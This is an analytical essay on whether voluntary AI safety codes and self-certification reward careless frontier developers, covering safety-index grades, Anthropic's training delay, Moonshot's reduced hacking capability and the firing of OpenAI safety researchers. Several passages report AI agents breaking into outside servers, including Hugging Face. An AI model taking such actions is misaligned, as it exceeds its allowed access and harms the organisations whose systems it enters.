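The Future of Life Institute's index grades five of the eight companies in the table of signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which signed the whole European Code, have the three highest grades, while Meta and xAI, which did not, both have a D. This pattern is what one would expect if careful companies were the ones that signed.

A ranking that places the three companies that signed above the two that refused proves very little about whether signing is linked to care. There are ten ways to pick three companies out of five, so if signing had nothing to do with care, the three signatories would still rank highest one time in ten. Researchers usually want that probability to be one in twenty or lower before they take a result seriously, and no ranking of three signatories and two refusers can meet that standard.

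Signing the Code can also raise a company's grade, because the Code requires a developer to have a safety framework and to document its tests, and the index gives marks for both. A company that signed and did only the paperwork would rise in the ranking. The three signatories have the most advanced models and large safety teams, and either could explain both why they signed and why they scored well.

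The index cannot be used to compare companies that signed the accord with those that declined, because all five graded companies signed it and the two that declined, Microsoft and Amazon, have no grade. If all eight companies were graded and those two came last, the probability of that happening by chance would be one in 28. That sounds like better evidence, but with three voluntary schemes and several rankings to choose from, a researcher who went looking would probably find some striking pattern by luck.

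Following the same companies over time would normally help show what signing changed, but the accord is only two months old. Rugaber and colleagues also point out that the signatories were already doing some of what it asks or had promised to, so if their controls look good in 2027, the accord may not be the reason. The loosened frameworks came after the companies signed the 2023 commitments, which would fit moral hazard, but competition also increased in those years, and there is no similar group of developers that never signed to compare them with.

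The measures conflict with one another. Anthropic and OpenAI are the most careful developers according to the index, but among the least careful by the number of incidents in the news or promises withdrawn. This is partly because they have the most capable models, publish the most and attract the most scrutiny, and eight companies are too few to correct for this.

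## Does self-certification change which companies build frontier AI?

The argument that lenient rules favour careless AI developers rests on five premises, and there is some evidence about each:

- Being safe costs a developer a lot of money or time.
- Outsiders can't see which developers pay that cost.
- The authorities rarely punish a false declaration.
- A developer that skips the work therefore gains money or speed.
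- That gain decides which developers survive.

If all the premises except the last are true, careless developers earn more than they should and careful ones may copy them, but the same companies keep building frontier AI.

### What safety has cost developers

Anthropic announced an expensive precaution on 30 November 2026. It had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company wanted time to better protect its model weights and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to safety work. IANS (2026), in *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, adds that the company postponed some product launches.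 Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay in January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

A six-week delay could cost a developer far more than a fine. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock-market filing. If all later growth at that rate came six weeks late, the company would lose roughly $2.6 billion in revenue in a quarter of that size. That estimate is probably too high, because much of the growth comes from models already on sale, but even a tenth of it would be 260 times California's maximum fine for a violation.

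Other precautions are much cheaper. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The model had become better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Before publishing the weights, Moonshot removed security-related material from two stages of training and kept the general coding tasks. In the test described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model received the source code of software such as the Linux kernel, with a short hint about a flaw, and had three attempts to write a working attack. A version trained on the full material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

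The model still did very well at other work. It scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, less than a point below Claude Opus 5.5 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). On 3 December it led all open-weight models on an index that combines many tests, scoring 337 against 323 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). In this case the developer gave up some dangerous ability and kept its lead over its closest rivals.

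However, Moonshot published the comparison only for hacking, so outsiders don't know how much higher the model would have scored on other tests without the cuts. A rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same hacking test, so anybody who wanted a model for attacking software could download a slightly better one. The cuts were also modest, since the released model still scored 81%, far above the 33.3% of its predecessor, Kimi K3. Deeper cuts might have done more harm to the model's programming ability, because finding flaws in software takes much of the same knowledge as writing it.

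The first premise is therefore true of safety measures that delay development, but not of every safety measure. A careless developer gains little by keeping some hacking material in its training data, but perhaps a great deal by starting its next model six weeks earlier than a careful developer.

### What outsiders can see and punish

Open weights make a developer's results easy to check. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, and NIST reported that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to write attacks. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

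The effort behind a result is much harder to check. Nobody outside Moonshot can test the version that solved 90.5% of the hacking tasks, so outsiders have only the company's word for the size of the reduction. They can't easily confirm when Anthropic starts pretraining either, or what the 100 reassigned employees are working on. The second premise is therefore partly true, because testers can see some differences between finished models but not how much each developer spent on them.

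A company that goes public has to reveal more about who makes its decisions. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, points out that under Anthropic's policy the chief executive and one other officer decide whether its risk assessments are adequate. He suggests that, before approving a launch, boards ask their finance chiefs to model a 90-day delay to see whether using a safeguard would cause a financial crisis. Investors can read such rules, but they won't know whether the company will follow them until a delay threatens a quarter's results.

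Developers have little to fear from the fines in the two state laws, and the European Union's larger ones are new. Selling shares exposes developers to another kind of penalty. The State of AI notes that a prospectus is a legal statement of what managers believe could go wrong, and that investors can hold the company liable for it. A blog post about safety carries less risk for the company.

Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that safety measures might slow the company's progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Lawyers put every risk they can think of into such documents, so the warning isn't a forecast. But it roughly matches the argument's fourth premise, and Anthropic would have to answer to its investors if the account were misleading.

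### Who has entered, merged or fallen behind

Seven companies signed the first White House AI commitments in July 2023, and one of them, Inflection AI, has since stopped building frontier models. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion that summer. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and Inflection turned to selling AI services to businesses. It was arguably a careful company, since Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded and ran it, had written a book about containing dangerous technologies. But its chatbot earned little money, and there was almost no AI law to comply with.

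Amazon also hired the founders of Adept in June that year, and Google rehired those of Character.AI in August. Adept said it would otherwise have had to spend a lot of effort raising money to train its models. Character.AI is a poor example of a careful firm driven out by careless ones, because families later sued it, alleging that its chatbots had harmed their children.

These companies ran short of money for computing, and spending on it has grown since. Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese business site's summary of the company's filing, puts computing and infrastructure at 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion in six months, which is far more than the paperwork costs.

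The companies that entered had money or chips from elsewhere. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and SpaceX, his rocket company, now owns it. DeepSeek began the same year as an offshoot of a Chinese hedge fund that had bought thousands of Nvidia chips. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) lists the most important open-weight releases. None of the four from 2023 came from China, but nine of the ten from January 2025 to August 2026 did.

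Meta released several of the earliest models on Lambert's list but none after July 2024. In 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for almost half of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive to lead a new AI team. Meta received a D in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, so its case suggests that a company with weak safety practices can fall behind too.

The newcomers in that index, xAI and DeepSeek, also have a D. That could be an early sign that lenient rules let careless firms in, though young companies have had less time to write the policies that earn higher grades. The newcomers have not pushed out the three companies with the best grades, which can afford both large safety teams and large amounts of computing power. Compliance costs don't explain any of the departures, so the departures don't yet support the last premise.

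### Where safety researchers go

A developer can lose its careful people and stay in business. This would weaken the company's safety culture, but it would not be selection by survival.

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI told the newspaper that they had broken its policies on sensitive information but did not say what they had shared, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and OpenAI responded that it had dismissed them for a "breach of trust", not for raising safety concerns.

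The researchers give a different account. OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate a July incident in which the company's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

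Outsiders can't judge between these accounts without knowing what the three shared. OpenAI has a fair point that a company can't let each employee decide which secrets to pass on, even to an organisation it has hired. But whoever is right, the dismissals may make other staff more cautious with outside evaluators. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports that the three said they feared this. If staff do become more cautious, a false declaration is less likely to be exposed.

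The news reports did not say where the three were going. Earlier leavers either joined another developer or started their own organisations. Jan Leike, who had helped to lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable systems, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to products. He then joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo and Miles Brundage also left OpenAI that year. Kokotajlo started the AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan used in the race model, and Brundage founded the institute that promotes independent audits.

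Researchers who move to a rival make the companies less alike, since one gains the caution that another loses. Those who leave for nonprofits take their caution out of the industry, though they may help outsiders check on developers. People also leave Anthropic, the company with the best reputation for safety. One of them, Coxon, joined in 2026 because of that reputation and then resigned. The State of AI relays his view that the safety work there is sincere but hard to protect while competitors press ahead. These are a handful of people who made the news, so they don't show which developers are losing safety staff fastest.

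### Does a reputation for safety pay?

If customers pay more for a careful developer's products, the extra revenue offsets some, and perhaps all, of the cost of being careful. Anthropic is the obvious case, because it has marketed itself as the safety-minded company since former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, and to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Huxiu. In November 2026 it sold shares to the public at $83 each.

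Anthropic may have gained some customers by refusing to give way to a very large one, the Pentagon. In early 2026 the American government wanted Anthropic to remove some limits on its models, and the company declined. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* relays an Axios report that Anthropic rose to the top of the download charts in Apple's app store in the following days.

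Most of its growth seems to have another cause. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits its lead largely to an early focus on selling to businesses. Mowshowitz thinks it did badly against OpenAI in the third quarter because customers disliked several of its models. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in at the start of that same quarter, so the incident did not visibly send its customers elsewhere. (Anthropic's own models had broken into other organisations' systems too, which may have left customers with nowhere obviously safer to go.)

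Investors have sent mixed signals about how much they value safety. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped when it announced the delay. Investors may value safety, or they may have taken the delay as a sign that the company was far enough ahead to wait. They also don't seem to mind low safety grades. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that a public safety grade for Anthropic fell to 1.7 in October 2025, and that the company's value then rose by more than $900 billion.

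It is also unclear whether Anthropic deserves its reputation. *What could be more topical on the EAF* describes a post on the Effective Altruism Forum accusing the company of weakening its safety policy without openly admitting it and of opposing strict regulation while appearing to support it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing played down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety. When people who follow the company closely disagree this much, ordinary customers can hardly know whether it is careful. They may reward a company for looking safe, which is a poor defence against a careless rival that works as hard on its image.

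Anthropic's shareholders have limited power to make it hurry. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), the founders hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders could therefore accept lower profits for the sake of safety, which would be harder for the owners of an ordinary listed company.

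### When developers become alike

Careful companies may also survive by becoming less careful. All three developers with the best grades have made some of their safety promises depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's policy now has a procedure for going ahead on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. According to Sharma, its board and its trust must both approve such a decision. The approvals are a real check, but the procedure also gives the company a formal way to do what its rivals are doing.

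Moonshot reasons similarly about hacking. It says it doesn't want open weights to extend what AI can do in cyberattacks, and that its model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A standard like this weakens whenever another developer releases a more dangerous model. If every developer judged its risks against the others', the least careful leading company would set the standard for all of them.

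A shortage of money doesn't explain very well why Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell short, although Shleifer argued that competition takes away the profits that let owners act ethically. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* puts the company's value at around $4 billion when it first made the promise. It dropped the promise in February 2026, the month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. It feared falling behind, and more money didn't remove that fear. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure is one reason companies keep going despite the danger, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

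Companies can copy good habits as well. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year, and most large developers now have one. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new model to help build later ones, and that it wants rivals to delay their work too. In October, Mowshowitz interpreted the company's filing to mean that it would not slow down alone, but a month later it briefly did. If rivals copy the delay, it will put Anthropic at very little disadvantage.

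On the whole, developers have become more alike without any of them having to leave the market.

### Objections and replies

Selection can affect which companies shape frontier AI even if none of them closes. Economists expect selection to matter in trades such as restaurants, where many firms open and close every year. Only five or six companies build the most capable models, and Google and Meta can pay for theirs out of advertising. But customers, staff and computing power move between developers all the time, and a careful developer that slipped from first place to fifth would have much less say in how the technology develops. With so few firms, a single departure would also matter a great deal.

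Another objection is that frontier developers work under closer scrutiny than Daihatsu or Randy Constant did. Journalists, government testers and rival researchers examine each new model within days. METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident a few weeks after OpenAI disclosed it, but could do so only because OpenAI had brought it in. Scrutiny also falls mainly on models the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached their published scores earlier with private models, and a company that uses a private model to build the next one may take its largest risks before any outsider sees that private model.

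Liability gives developers a reason to be careful even if nobody checks their declarations, and that reason has become stronger as they have grown richer. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, so a court could collect very large damages from it. Liability doesn't help with the worst outcomes, because no court could award damages if AI killed everyone. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic safety researcher, told City AM that he puts the risk of that happening within the next decade at more than 10%. A newcomer with a few hundred million dollars also has much less to lose than Anthropic, so liability may restrain established companies more than the start-ups that want to overtake them.

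The hardest objection to answer is that Chinese developers don't sign American accords, so an American company that spends time on safety could lose to them even if every American declaration were honest. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and another Chinese model can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic earns its money from. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts an open model two points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a widely used index, at 30% of the price, though Mozilla campaigns for open software and so has reason to stress this. On Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models, and Anthropic's six-week delay uses up nearly half of that lead.

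This objection has partial answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model and of having access to restricted Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If he is right, Moonshot's success depends partly on a competitor's work, and better security and export controls would slow it down more than looser American safety rules would. A government can also apply its rules to every model that companies sell in its market, wherever they trained it, but it can't do much about weights that anyone can download. On this point the doubters are at least partly right. Stricter checks at home would protect careful American developers from careless American ones, but not from foreign competition.

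### What would count as evidence

Closures are a poor test of whether self-certification favours careless developers, because there will be few closures. Suppose three of six developers are careful and two of the six leave the market. Even if carelessness gave no advantage, there would be a one in five chance that both were careful. For the result to be as unlikely as one in twenty, all three careful developers would have to leave before any careless one, and by then the finding would be too late to use.

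Changes in market share would be better evidence, because they happen every quarter. Anthropic's delay is a useful case to follow. If OpenAI and Google don't slow down, and Anthropic's business customers move to them during 2027 because its next model arrived late, that would support selection by survival. If Anthropic keeps its customers, a six-week delay is probably too short to decide which company leads. Neither result would prove much alone, since customers also leave over prices and bad models, as they may have done in the third quarter of 2026.

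The test also needs a measure of care that doesn't depend on what the companies publish. If the auditors hired under the White House accord recorded which tests each company ran and how long each test took, researchers could compare those records with later changes in revenue and staff. If the companies that tested most lost market share, that would be strong evidence for the argument, provided that their rivals had declared the same standards and skipped the work. If the thorough companies grew as fast as the others, that would count against the argument.

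Maier suggests that other developers could report the kind of comparison Moonshot made, with and without a safety measure. Twenty such comparisons, covering both general and dangerous abilities, would show which precautions every developer could easily take and which ones give a real advantage to developers that skip them. They would also help separate selection from imitation. A company that dropped only the precautions that put it at a disadvantage would probably be responding to competition, while one that also let the easy ones lapse would more likely have a weak safety culture.
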